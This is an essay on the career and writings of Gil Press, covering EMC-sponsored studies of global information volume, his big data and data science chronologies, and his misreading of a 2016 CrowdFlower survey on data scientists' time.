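# Gil Press: From Technology Marketing at EMC to Writing the History of Data and AI

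## Press's career at NORC, Digital Equipment, EMC and gPress

Gil Press is a marketing consultant who writes about the history of computing, data and artificial intelligence. Earlier in his career he worked in research and marketing at NORC, a survey research organisation, and at two Massachusetts technology companies, Digital Equipment Corporation and EMC. He is managing partner of the consultancy gPress and has written for Forbes as an outside contributor.

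Much of his writing traces the history of big data and data science. Big data means data sets too large for ordinary tools to store or analyse, and also the business of using them. Data science uses statistics and computing to draw usable findings from data. Press came to both subjects from technology marketing. EMC sold data storage, so it had an interest in customers hearing how fast data was growing. Working there would have let Press see part of this history first-hand, but it would also have given him a stake in how people tell it. That matters in the disputes over how much credit he and EMC deserve for starting the discussion of big data, and how far readers can rely on his histories and survey reports.

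This kind of marketing, called thought leadership, promotes a company by publishing research and ideas instead of advertising its products. A storage company might, for example, pay for a study of how much information the world produces each year, measured in exabytes. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, or the capacity of a million one-terabyte drives, and a thousand exabytes make a zettabyte. Such a study can get readers thinking about storage without mentioning any product.

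An idea also has to spread to help a company. Forrester argued in *Thought Leaders Are Good Story-Tellers* that thought leadership "depends critically on communication", and compared thought leaders to founders and trailblazers more than to seers. If that's right, a marketer can deserve much of the credit for making an idea famous without being the first to have it.

### Two author notes

Most of the public information about Press's employment comes from two short, undated author notes. *Gil Press*, on the website of Foreign Policy magazine, lists "senior marketing and research management positions at NORC, DEC [Digital Equipment], and EMC". *All posts by Gil Press*, on the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine Ubiquity, describes him as a former "research and marketing executive" at the same three organisations.

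The two notes agree, but Press probably supplied both, as contributors usually do. There is no reason to doubt the list of employers, but neither note gives a job title or a year for any of the three posts, or separates the research jobs from the marketing jobs. Press may have done research at NORC and marketing at EMC, but the wording would also fit a mixture at each employer. Neither note contains the phrase "thought leadership". Both list NORC first and EMC last, which is probably the order in which Press worked for them.

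### NORC and Digital Equipment

NORC began as the National Opinion Research Center and has long been based at the University of Chicago. It designs and runs large surveys, including its best known, the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. It is the only one of the three employers whose main product was research. A job there would have given Press some grounding in how surveys work, which is relevant to his later writing about other people's surveys. His role at NORC and how long he worked there are unknown.

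According to the Computer History Museum's *Digital Equipment Corporation*, Ken Olsen and Harlan Anderson left MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1957 to start the computer maker Digital Equipment in a former wool mill in Maynard, Massachusetts, with $70,000 from a venture capital firm that took 70% of the stock. For three years the company made logic circuits for test equipment, then introduced its first computer, the PDP-1, in 1960. The PDP-8 of 1965 helped make it the leader in minicomputers, machines small and cheap enough for a single laboratory or department to own. Revenue reached $3.2 billion in 1981, and at its peak Digital Equipment was the second largest computer company in the world. It had no strategy for the personal computer and declined in the 1990s, and Compaq bought it in 1998.

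Press's time at Digital Equipment must fall within those dates, since the company was no longer independent after 1998. In a Ubiquity post about Steve Jobs, Press recalls standing in a packed Symphony Hall in Boston in October 1988 to see the NeXT computer, a day or two after its San Francisco launch. That would fit with a job at a computer company in the Boston area, but the post's summary doesn't include his employer, and many people who didn't work for Digital Equipment also went to see the machine.

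### EMC

EMC was founded in 1979 and was based in Hopkinton, Massachusetts. It sold systems, software and services for storing and managing information, mostly to large organisations. In an announcement for an evening with former chief executive Michael Ruettgers, the Computer History Museum said EMC had revenue of $8.2 billion in 2004 and more than 25,000 employees. The museum also said that, between October 1990 and October 2000, EMC's shares did better than any other stock on the New York Stock Exchange had ever done over ten years.

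EMC's marketing had for some time been about information in general as much as about disks. EMC (2001) launched a brand campaign in which Jack Garrahan, its vice president of global marketing, said successful companies were choosing to become "information-centric rather than computer-centric". The company had also begun to pay for research. Lyman and Varian (2000) thanked it for financially supporting *How Much Information?*, their estimate of the world's output of information. EMC (2010) later publicised a Council for Information Advantage, whose members included its own chief information officer, the chief information officer of JPMorgan Chase, and senior technology managers from Boeing, Bank of America and ESPN. Such a council is nearly pure thought leadership, because the advice comes from well-known customers and the vendor appears as just another member.

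These projects illustrate the sort of company Press worked for. They don't settle which of them, if any, he worked on.

The employee magazine EMC.now (2009) places Press at EMC in the first quarter of 2009. The masthead of that quarter's issue lists him as one of seven editorial board members but gives no job titles for them.

EMC.now was a quarterly for "the EMC community worldwide". Companies publish such magazines to keep staff informed and supportive, and in early 2009 staff needed some persuading. Monya Keane, the editor, opened the issue by admitting that the economic news was close to "code-red". She then contrasted Forrester's forecast of 1.6% growth in technology spending for 2009 with the industry's falls of 15–20% in 2001 and 2002. The news pages reported record 2008 revenue of $14.88 billion, up 12%. The cover story praised the company's almost 3,000 technology consultants, who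 explain products to customers before a sale closes, and a feature described new offices in Nigeria and Kenya.

Employees could also write in and get an answer from a manager. One wanted Staples and Best Buy to stock EMC's basic storage products. Jay Krone, a marketing director, replied that shops already carried some of the company's consumer products, but that the smallest system in its CLARiiON line started at $8,000. The issue also had a history column about a small team at another company, Data General, who had invented what became the core of CLARiiON while expecting to lose their jobs at any moment. Keane said the lesson for current staff was "Don't stop being amazing".

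The magazine used an analyst firm's numbers to describe the market and a piece of computer history to make a point about the present. Press later did a good deal of both in public, but it would be a stretch to trace the habit to EMC.now. The masthead doesn't describe what editorial board members did, and their work could have ranged from choosing the stories to reading a draft once a quarter. The issue does establish that Press had some part in EMC's internal communications in early 2009. He presumably moved to gPress later.

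### The ON interviews

Press's best-documented work from these years is a set of interviews for the magazine ON. InfoStory, one of his blogs, reprints five of them, dated from June 2008 to June 2010. He and Jason Rubin interviewed Tom Davenport and Andrew McAfee about using social software inside companies, and later Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, at his office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He and Chris Kane interviewed the management writer Jim Champy. His solo interviews were with Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for local networks, and the writer Nicholas Carr.

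In these interviews, Press comes across as well prepared, with views of his own. When Carr argued that the internet was training people's brains to be distracted, Press objected that earlier media had never connected people socially. He wrote afterwards that people could surely choose how much control to keep over their lives. With Metcalfe, he brought up Metcalfe's Law, the rule that a network's value grows with the square of the number of machines on it. Press suggested applying it separately to linked computers, linked documents and linked people, and Metcalfe answered that he had "never thought of it that way".

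Metcalfe also told Press that the law started as a slide he made for a sales presentation at 3Com, his networking company, to give customers a reason to build bigger Ethernets. Metcalfe showed the diagram to the writer George Gilder in 1993. Gilder called it a law, and the sales argument came to be widely accepted.

The reprints carry the line "First published in ON magazine" but don't name a publisher. If a technology vendor published ON, the interviews were thought leadership, and good examples of it, with well-known people discussing ideas and hardly mentioning products. The dates would fit EMC as the publisher, since the Champy interview falls in the same quarter as the EMC.now issue, but that is only a coincidence of timing.

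### gPress and the blogs

Both author notes list Press as managing partner of gPress, the only job title on record for him. The Foreign Policy note describes the firm as "a marketing, publishing, and research consultancy", while the note on the Ubiquity blog, written for computing professionals, describes it as "a social sciences and market research consultancy". The business may have changed between the two notes, or Press may have adjusted the description to suit the audience.

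Neither description includes a founding date or names a client. The missing client list matters more because Press went on to write about technology companies for a general readership. Without a client list, readers can't check whether a company in one of his articles was also paying gPress, though nothing suggests that this happened.

The Foreign Policy note names two of Press's blogs, What's The Big Data? and Pressed Data. The third, InfoStory, was running by 3 September 2010, the date on its reprint of the Carr interview, *Nicholas Carr, June 2010* (2010). That autumn Press proposed a motto for InfoStory, George Santayana's line about people who cannot remember the past, and followed it with Santayana's remark that history "is always written wrong, and so always needs to be rewritten". The newest posts in the *Author Archives* of GilPress, the name Press uses on the site, date from about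 April 2018, judging by the anniversaries they mark. By then Press was using InfoStory partly to direct readers to work elsewhere, and a post from late 2017 in the same archives ends by sending them to "the article on Forbes.com".

As the blogs grew, Press's corporate background became less visible. When the magazine Big Data Innovation reprinted a history of big data by Press in its 2013 annual review, the byline was "Big Data Expert", with no mention of EMC or gPress. Press's profile in the *Author Archives* of GilPress shows more of the commercial side. It reads "I launched the Big Data conversation; writing, research, marketing services", followed by links to two of the blogs. The large historical claim comes just before a list of services for sale, so it also serves partly as advertising.

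## EMC's studies of the world's information, and who started the big data discussion

Press wrote "I launched the Big Data conversation" in the GilPress profile on his InfoStory blog, but gave no grounds for the claim there. He probably meant the studies of the world's information that EMC paid for from 2000 onwards. He probably didn't mean that he coined the term, because the computer scientists Michael Cox and David Ellsworth had used "big data" in print in 1997. If he meant the studies, the claim holds only if they started the discussion that people later called big data, and if Press played a main part in them and wasn't just one of the EMC employees who helped.

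There is a fair case that the studies started a discussion, but the evidence for Press's own role is a single line in a list of acknowledgements.

### How Much Information?

The first study was *How Much Information?*, by Peter Lyman and Hal Varian of the University of California, Berkeley. Disk prices were falling so fast that an ordinary person would soon be able to store a copy of almost everything ever recorded, and Lyman and Varian wanted to know how much that was. They credited earlier work by Ithiel de Sola Pool, who examined the flow of information in the United States around 1980, and Michael Lesk, who estimated the total stock in 1997. Hilbert (2012), in *How to Measure "How Much Information"?*, traced the question back to the Library of Alexandria, where Aristotle's student Demetrius had to count the books.

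For each medium, Lyman and Varian worked out how much the world produced in a year and how many terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) it would fill. Then they adjusted for copies and compression and added up the results. Books are the simplest case. Publishers brought out 968,735 titles a year, by a UNESCO count. Scanned at 40 megabytes a book, these would fill 39 terabytes. Compressing the scans reduces that to 8 terabytes, which Lyman and Varian used as their upper estimate. Keeping only the plain text reduces it to 1 terabyte, their lower estimate. So even with a good count of titles, the result depends heavily on what counts as a book's information.

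The grand total for 1999 was between 635,480 and 2,120,539 terabytes. Lyman and Varian gave this as "between 1 and 2 exabytes", or about 250 megabytes for every person on earth, though their lower total was only 0.64 exabytes. A copy from 24 October 2000 gave the lower total as 693,930 terabytes, because the subtotal for magnetic media was 58,000 terabytes more than the sum of its rows. They had corrected the error by 10 November.

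Most of the gap between the two totals comes from hard disks. For the upper estimate, Lyman and Varian counted all the disk capacity that manufacturers shipped in 1999 as full of original content. For the lower one, they guessed what share of each kind of disk held original content.

| Disks in | Capacity shipped (upper estimate, terabytes) | Share assumed original | Lower estimate, terabytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
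| Personal computers | 766,000 | 1% | 7,660 |
| Departmental servers | 460,000 | 35% | 161,000 |
| Enterprise servers | 167,000 | 65% | 108,550 |

Lyman and Varian got the 1% for personal computers by assuming that a typical owner had 100 megabytes of original data on a new machine's disk of about 10 gigabytes. They reasoned that most people used their computers for word processing and spreadsheets, which take up little room. They marked this with "[???]", their sign for a questionable assumption. A guess of 10% would have raised the row to 76,600 terabytes and the lower total to about 704,000. This row accounts for about half the difference between the lower and upper totals.

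Deciding what to include mattered even more. In their chapter on magnetic media, Lyman and Varian estimated the original recordings on blank VHS tapes at 1,120,000 terabytes a year, assuming that a fifth of the tape held original material. Their summary table has no row for these recordings, which would have nearly tripled the lower total.

The result is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Lyman and Varian presented it as a rough one. For disks, the upper figure is the storage industry's shipments rather than a real measurement of information, and it makes up about two thirds of the upper total. When they reported that magnetic storage was the fastest-growing medium, they were largely reporting that the capacity disk makers shipped was doubling each year, which EMC had every reason to want people to hear.

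### IDC's digital universe

In 2007 EMC began sponsoring a new series of studies by the market research firm IDC on what IDC called the digital universe, all the digital information that people and machines create and copy in a year. Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues (2007) estimated in *The Expanding Digital Universe* that it totaled 161 exabytes in 2006 and forecast that it would reach 988 exabytes in 2010.

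IDC already tracked sales of cameras, phones and computers for its clients, so its analysts started from devices. For each of 49 kinds of device or application, they forecast how many would be in use and estimated how many pictures, calls or emails they would produce in a year. They converted these to megabytes and then estimated how often people copied each item. About a quarter of the 161 exabytes was original and the rest copies.

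IDC's 161 exabytes can't be compared directly with Berkeley's 1 or 2 to show that the world's information grew a hundredfold in seven years, because IDC deliberately included copies and Lyman and Varian tried to exclude them. The original quarter of IDC's total, about 40 exabytes, isn't comparable either. Lyman and Varian counted content that people stored, including on paper and film, while IDC counted only digital information, whether or not anyone kept it. Phone calls, which Lyman and Varian left out of their main total, made up close to 20% of what IDC counted as created in 2006.

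IDC counted a digital television programme once as an original, then counted the broadcasts people watched as copies of it. The total therefore rose as households bought digital sets, even if broadcasters made nothing new.

IDC soon raised its numbers. Gantz, Chute and colleagues (2008), in *The Diverse and Exploding Digital Universe*, put 2007 at 281 exabytes, 10% more than IDC had expected a year earlier, partly because they had changed how they estimated copying. Gantz and Reinsel (2012), in *The Digital Universe in 2020*, noted that IDC had later revised its 2010 figure from the forecast 988 exabytes to 1,227, an increase of 24%. The first forecast was therefore too low by IDC's later count. This counts against the suspicion that IDC inflated the forecast to please a sponsor, although IDC produced both figures for the same sponsor.

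### Useful measurement or storage marketing

The best argument for the studies is that they produced estimates that few others had the money to attempt. The later university studies also needed corporate support. Microsoft Research, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and EMC helped fund the Berkeley follow-up, *How Much Information? 2003* (2003). When UC San Diego set up a successor programme in 2008, its partners included AT&T, Cisco, IBM and Seagate.

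EMC's funding also doesn't seem to have stopped the Berkeley researchers from working openly. They put their spreadsheets online, marked their guesses, asked readers for corrections, and in 2003 revised some of the 1999 estimates. They even published a result that might have made storage buyers hesitate. Americans' hours with media had risen only 1.7% between 1992 and 2000, so people were using a shrinking share of the information available to them.

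One reason to call the Berkeley study marketing is that EMC "was quick to pitch the study to Wall Street", as Feder and Friedman (2001) reported in the New York Times. EMC presented it alongside analysts' projections that storage would take 70% of information technology budgets by 2005. EMC's shares had risen enormously in the 1990s, and investors needed a reason to think the growth would last. When faced with the worry that such projections might be wildly inflated, chief executive Michael Ruettgers replied that the Berkeley figures might well be too conservative. They left out duplicates, which were one of the fastest-growing parts of the storage business. Six years later, an IDC study funded by EMC included duplicates, which made its total much larger, though there is no evidence that EMC asked for this.

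EMC's executives kept using the figures in talks. James Rothnie, the chief technology officer, cited the Berkeley study in a 2001 keynote on storage, according to *EMC's Vision*. *Individuals Power the Information Explosion* reports a 2008 talk in which Joe Tucci, who by then headed the company, described the 281 exabytes as 4 million times the information in all books ever written. Tucci also opened EMC's 2009 customer conference, where the company presented that year's IDC study. Channel Insider summed up EMC's message as "it's good to be in the data business".

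EMC's announcements were less careful than the research. In *Groundbreaking study forecasts a 988 billion gigabytes of digital information* (2007), EMC claimed that IDC had measured the digital information created and copied in the world "for the first time". Gantz and colleagues wrote that their research followed on from Berkeley's, and claimed only to be the first to size and forecast the entire digital universe. In *New Study Forecasts Explosive Growth Of The Digital Universe* (2008), EMC again called the research "groundbreaking" and promoted a calculator for working out one's own digital footprint.

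Parts of IDC's 2007 paper also read like a case for buying storage. Gantz and colleagues predicted that in 2007 the world would for the first time create more information (255 exabytes) than it had room to store (246). They conceded that much of it, such as television that nobody records, would never need storing. They expected organisations to develop more "information-centric" computing, which suited a sponsor that called itself "the world leader in information infrastructure solutions". They also recommended information lifecycle management, which means storing data according to its value and eventually deleting it. Channel Insider described that as EMC's preferred name for its business.

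IDC's totals were also harder to check than Berkeley's. IDC published only broad categories, partly to protect the underlying device forecasts that its clients had paid for, so outsiders couldn't redo the sums as they could with Berkeley's spreadsheets.

On balance, the Berkeley study looks like academic research that a storage company found very useful. The IDC series was closer to marketing, though it included real measurement.

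### Press's part in the studies

Lyman and Varian's acknowledgements, under the heading "Overall", thank Rita Gildea and Gil Press of EMC, Jim Gray of Microsoft, Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs, and Dave Patterson and Robert Wilensky of Berkeley. Press was therefore at EMC by November 2000, more than eight years before he appeared on the masthead of EMC's employee magazine. This acknowledgement is the only direct link between Press and any of these studies.

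Lyman and Varian didn't explain what any of the six did. They cited published work by Gray and Odlyzko, so those two probably advised on the substance. Gildea and Press came from the sponsor and could have arranged the money, supplied industry data or commented on drafts. One would expect to find Press's name in this list whether he had proposed the study to EMC or was only the sponsor's contact. Any credit based on the list belongs to Gildea as much as to Press.

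The IDC papers offer even less evidence of Press's role. The 2007 paper lists nine IDC authors and doesn't mention Press, and the 2008 and 2012 papers also list only IDC authors. In 2010 EMC described an IDC study as "commissioned by EMC" but didn't credit anyone at the company with the idea. Beyond his own general claim, nothing on record so far shows that Press commissioned the Berkeley study or the IDC series. He may have done so, since white papers seldom name the sponsor's marketing staff.

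Whether or not the studies started the big data discussion, the Berkeley study, which EMC had paid for, quickly drew public discussion of how much information the world produces. Shenk (2000), in *Information*, told public radio listeners in October 2000 that the study aimed for the impossible. The Economist charted its upper estimate the same month, and the New York Times report followed in January.

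Gantz and colleagues didn't use the term "big data" in 2007. In *World Data More Than Doubling Every Two Years* (June 2011), EMC described "Big Data", alongside the digital universe, as a force changing society. In December 2012, Gantz and Reinsel dated the term's rise across the technology industry to "last year". By then they were stressing analysis more than storage. They estimated that 23% of the 2012 digital universe, or 643 exabytes, would be useful if tagged and analysed, but that only 3% of the useful part was tagged. That year, EMC said it expected big data analytics to become the "killer app" of the next wave of information technology.

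Other large firms were already promoting the subject in 2011. On InfoStory, Press shared their work, including McKinsey's warning that the United States was short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with analytical expertise, and an IBM study based on interviews with more than 3,000 chief information officers.

The evidence supports a smaller claim than the one in Press's profile. He helped in some way with a study that got journalists and investors talking about the growth of information, roughly a decade before big data became the usual name for the subject. Before crediting him with launching that discussion, we would need someone else involved, such as Varian or Gildea, to say that the study was his idea.

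## Press's histories of data and computing, and the Forbes columns

Press began writing history in public by marking anniversaries. His blog InfoStory ran a series called "This day in information", with each entry about something that had happened on that date. An early InfoStory entry covers Philo Farnsworth, who transmitted an image purely electronically in 1927, aged 21. The entry's best anecdote, which Press took from Wikipedia, is that the moon landing finally convinced Farnsworth that television was worthwhile.

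By May 2011 Press was publishing these notes almost daily. The GilPress archive for that month includes entries on the founding of the International Telegraph Union in 1865 and AT&T's sending of pictures by telephone wire in 1924. Within days he also wrote about Samuel Morse's first telegraph message from Washington to Baltimore, the memo in which Bob Metcalfe invented Ethernet, and the first Dow Jones Industrial Average. In his later histories, which are just as broad, he treats big data as a late stage in a long growth of information.

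Press interviewed Metcalfe again the same month, this time for the ACM's magazine Ubiquity. Metcalfe was about to move to the University of Texas as a professor of innovation and was planning a book on Metcalfe's Law (Press, 2011, *Bob Metcalfe is Going Meta on Innovation*).

Metcalfe set out the arithmetic behind his law. Suppose each user costs C to connect and each connection is worth A. A network of N users costs C × N and is worth A × N², so it becomes worthwhile once N passes C/A. If a user costs $100 to connect and a connection is worth $1, the network needs 100 users to break even. If the cost falls to $5, it needs only five. Metcalfe gave roughly this explanation for why people find Facebook useful with a handful of friends. Critics of the law argue that value grows more slowly, in proportion to N × log N. Metcalfe told Press that nobody had fitted either curve to real networks,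 and that he wanted to try.

Press sometimes challenged Metcalfe. When Metcalfe offered Silicon Valley "schmoozing" as an example of the network effect, Press replied that this was networking, which is something else. Metcalfe made a better challenge when he responded to Press's remark that breakthroughs often come from looking beyond one discipline by asking, "Is there any evidence for that?" He believed it himself but knew only anecdotes to support it. He had a similar doubt about the fame of Bell Labs, because people praise its output and forget that 25,000 people worked there. Lists of milestones have the same weakness, because they include only the papers that turned out to matter.

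### How data became big

Press started making milestone chronologies, histories told as dated lists of publications and events, in 2012. In April, he wrote in Ubiquity's *Milestones in the Evolution of “What is Data Science?”* (2012) that he was researching the origins of data science, and he asked readers for milestones he had missed. His second chronology, *How Data Became Big* (Press, 2012), followed on 7 June. A typical entry has a date, a name and a title, followed by a quotation or a figure.

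Press's big data list grew out of the history of measuring data. *How Data Became Big*, published in Ubiquity, covers "attempts to quantify the growth rate in the volume of data", or what people had long called the information explosion. EMC, his former employer, had paid for studies that tried to measure the same growth, so Press was partly tracing the history behind them.

The trade site SmartData Collective carried the whole list, which has 26 entries from 1944 to April 2012. About 15 are measurements or forecasts of how much information exists. The phrase "big data" appears in the titles or quoted passages of only four of the listed works, the earliest from 1997.

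The list opens with Fremont Rider, the librarian of Wesleyan University, who estimated in 1944 that American university libraries were doubling in size every sixteen years. Rider speculated that at that rate Yale's library would have about 200 million volumes in 2040, on more than 6,000 miles of shelves. That is six doublings, or a 64-fold increase, which implies that Yale started with about 3 million volumes. It would have needed about 60 million by 2012 to keep pace, and it had far fewer. Press doesn't mention this shortfall, but he did follow up on some newer forecasts, noting that Cisco's 2008 forecast of internet traffic had held up well and that the amount of digital data had exceeded IDC's first forecast.

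Several entries in Press's list, published decades apart, suggest that the supply of information has outgrown people's consumption of it, though Press never connects them. In 1975, a Japanese government census found supply growing much faster than consumption. Ithiel de Sola Pool reported in 1983 that the words available to Americans through 17 media grew by 8.9% a year between 1960 and 1977, while the words they actually took in grew by 2.9%. Over the whole period, supply rose about fourfold and consumption by about 60%. A 2012 study estimated that Americans had almost a thousand minutes of media available for every minute they could spend on it.

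He also says little about why data grew, though two entries come close to an explanation. In 1980, I. A. Tjomsland told a conference on mass storage that people keep large amounts of data because they can't tell which of it is obsolete, and because the penalty for keeping it is less obvious than the penalty for discarding something useful. Another entry gives 1996 as the year digital storage became more cost-effective than paper. Cheap storage and a reluctance to delete would account for much of the growth, but Press lists them as dated events without identifying them as causes.

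A more serious omission in this version is that Press doesn't say that EMC sponsored two of the studies he lists, or that he had worked there. He calls *How Much Information?* the "first comprehensive study" of its kind, and IDC's 2007 paper the first to estimate and forecast the digital data created and copied each year. His claim for the IDC paper is close to the one in EMC's own announcement. Press wasn't hiding the job, since the biography alongside his Ubiquity posts lists EMC as a former employer. He also takes no credit for himself in the list and reports the findings fairly, but he should have disclosed EMC's funding and his connection to the company.

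Press said he had left out some related subjects, including attempts to measure the information economy in money and most of the literature on "information overload". He again ended by asking readers what he had overlooked.

### Firsts and starting points

Press was careful about the first use of "big data". In 1997, Michael Cox and David Ellsworth presented a paper on making images from scientific data sets too large for a computer's main memory, and sometimes for its disk. They called this difficulty "the problem of big data". The usual solution was to buy more memory or disks, but Cox and Ellsworth proposed having the program load pieces of the data as it needed them.

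Press described this as the first article in the ACM digital library to use the term, which anyone with access to the library can check. The claim doesn't rule out an earlier use elsewhere, such as in a magazine, a talk or a sales brochure. insideHPC's *A Brief History of Big Data*, which referred readers to the Forbes version in May 2013, reproduced the entry, including the words "in the ACM digital library".

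Deciding where data science began was harder. The 2012 list, which SmartData Collective also published, opens with the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In a 1974 book, Naur defined data science as the science of dealing with data once they exist, and he left other fields to study how the data relate to the world.

By the time the Forbes version came out in 2013, Press had moved the start of his chronology back to 1962, when John Tukey published *The Future of Data Analysis*. Solutions Review's *Forbes Short History on How Data Science Got So Sexy* and VMware both mention the new starting point. Solutions Review also mentions the database marketing of the 1980s and 1990s, which is missing from the 2012 list. Tukey, a statistician, argued that analysing data was a science in its own right, but he wrote of "data analysis", not "data science", so starting with him made the chronology more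 a history of the idea than of the phrase. That was probably an improvement, though it also shows how much the starting point depends on what the historian chooses to look for.

The phrase "data science" is older than Naur's book. In *Data Science from 1963 to 2012*, Alvarado (2023) found a Data Science Corporation, set up by a former IBM employee in 1962, and a Data Sciences Laboratory, founded by the US Air Force in 1963. The laboratory worked on pattern recognition, machine learning and neural networks, so it was closer to modern data science than Naur's definition was. Press never called Naur the first to use the phrase, but readers will naturally assume that the first entry in a list is the earliest use. Alvarado avoids this problem by not claiming to have found the first use.

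Alvarado also arranges the history as a series of milestones, but offers a reason why the term "data science" kept coming back. Since the 1960s, instruments such as radars and satellites have produced more data than computers could process, and people have used the term for the work of closing that gap.

Press's list can mislead readers about what a data scientist is, because it presents definitions of very different jobs in order of date, without comment. The 2005 entry quotes the National Science Board's definition, which includes librarians, archivists and curators who look after scientific data. In a 2011 entry, DJ Patil recalls settling on the title for teams at Facebook and LinkedIn whose work was meant to have an immediate effect on the business. Alvarado argues that recent usage has obscured the older meaning, the management of scientific data. Press's list also gives the newer meaning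 more room, because half of the 22 entries fall between May 2009 and September 2011.

For InfoStory's *A Very Short History of Information Technology (IT)*, Press picked only three top milestones, and asked why he had chosen them and why anyone should bother to look back.

### Who reused the lists

Press (2012) is a list of short, separate entries, which makes it easy to excerpt. The data mining site KDnuggets ran an excerpt in *A Very Short History of Data Science*, dated 26 April. The excerpt kept the entries for 1974, 1989 and 1996 and dropped the one for 1977, but still read smoothly. The 1989 entry is about a workshop organised by Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, who also founded KDnuggets. In the comments, a reader named Yun Xiong responded with papers on "dataology" from Fudan University in Shanghai, but it is unclear whether Press used them.

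Software companies and trade sites also picked up the Forbes versions. Solutions Review credited the data science history to Forbes in its headline, although Press was an outside contributor to Forbes rather than a staff writer. It also told readers that his many years at EMC made his perspective worth their attention, but didn't mention that they gave him a stake in the subject.

In April 2014 insideHPC reused the headline *A Brief History of Big Data* for an interactive timeline that the software vendor Winshuttle had made with "Gil Press of Forbes". The timeline ran from the 1930s to predictions about the future of data. It was thought leadership of the kind EMC had practised, based on Press's history, and the Forbes name added some prestige. Winshuttle is the closest thing to a named client of gPress, but it is unknown whether the company paid for his work.

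These sites found the lists useful, but none of their posts corrects or adds an entry, so the reuse is evidence of Press's reach but not of his accuracy.

### The CrowdFlower survey

In a Forbes column, Press reported a widely repeated figure on how data scientists spend their time. It came from a survey published in March 2016 by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data cleaning and labelling. Press put the number of respondents at about 80 and wrote: "Data scientists spend 60% of their time on cleaning and organizing data." He added the 19% spent collecting data sets and concluded that preparation took up about 80% of the job. Guess quoted the column at length in *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*.

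The trade journalist David Ramel read the same numbers differently. In *Data Scientists Love Jobs, Dislike What They Do Most*, Ramel (2016) correctly reported that 60% of respondents spent most of their time cleaning data. CrowdFlower had asked which task took the most time, and these respondents chose cleaning and organising, so the percentages are shares of people. In total, 79% of respondents named either cleaning or collecting as their biggest task, but this figure doesn't measure how many hours anyone spent on either.

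An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Ten data scientists each work a 40-hour week, divided as follows.

| Weekly hours | Cleaning | Collecting | Modelling | Reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of six people | 14 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Each of two people | 6 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Each of the last two | 6 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| All ten together | 108 | 72 | 120 | 100 |

Six of the ten people would name cleaning as their biggest task and two would name collecting, or 80% in total. Yet cleaning and collecting take 180 of the 400 hours, or 45%. Modelling takes more hours than cleaning, though only two people would name it. If the hours were divided differently, the share could exceed 80%, so the survey can't establish how much time goes to cleaning and collecting.

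In 2018, Kaggle, which runs data science competitions, asked directly about time. Its respondents reported spending about 11% of a typical project gathering data and 15% cleaning it. Because these are shares of time, they can be added, for a total of about 26%. Kaggle surveyed different people two years after CrowdFlower did, so its result doesn't disprove the 80% figure for CrowdFlower's respondents, but it makes that figure harder to believe as a general rule.

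Press also made a smaller error, if Guess copied the column correctly. He wrote that 19% of respondents liked collecting data least, but CrowdFlower's figure was 21%, so his total of 76% who disliked some form of preparation most should have been 78%. With only about 80 respondents, a difference of two points is one or two people. Even in a random sample of that size, the 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

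The mistake was easy to make. CrowdFlower itself cited a New York Times estimate that this sort of work took up to 80% of a data scientist's time. Press called the findings "yet another confirmation" of a familiar complaint, citing Mike Driscoll on the pain of "data munging" in 2009 and Josh Wills calling himself a "data janitor" in 2013. He knew this history well, having quoted Driscoll in his 2012 list, which may be why he didn't question a number that fitted it so neatly. One bad column doesn't discredit all his survey reporting, but the error was in the main finding, and someone who had worked at a survey organisation should have caught it. Percentages from these columns are therefore worth checking against the original surveys before use.

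### Artificial intelligence

Press later wrote about artificial intelligence for Forbes, including a chronology of the field's history. There seems to be no independent account of what he argued there about AI hype or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). The closest source is an undated InfoStory post about predictions in general, in which Press wrote that many are "what the forecasters want the future to be" or extensions of what they already know. That could apply equally to people who dismissed AI and people who oversold it, and the post contains no AI forecast by Press to compare with later events.
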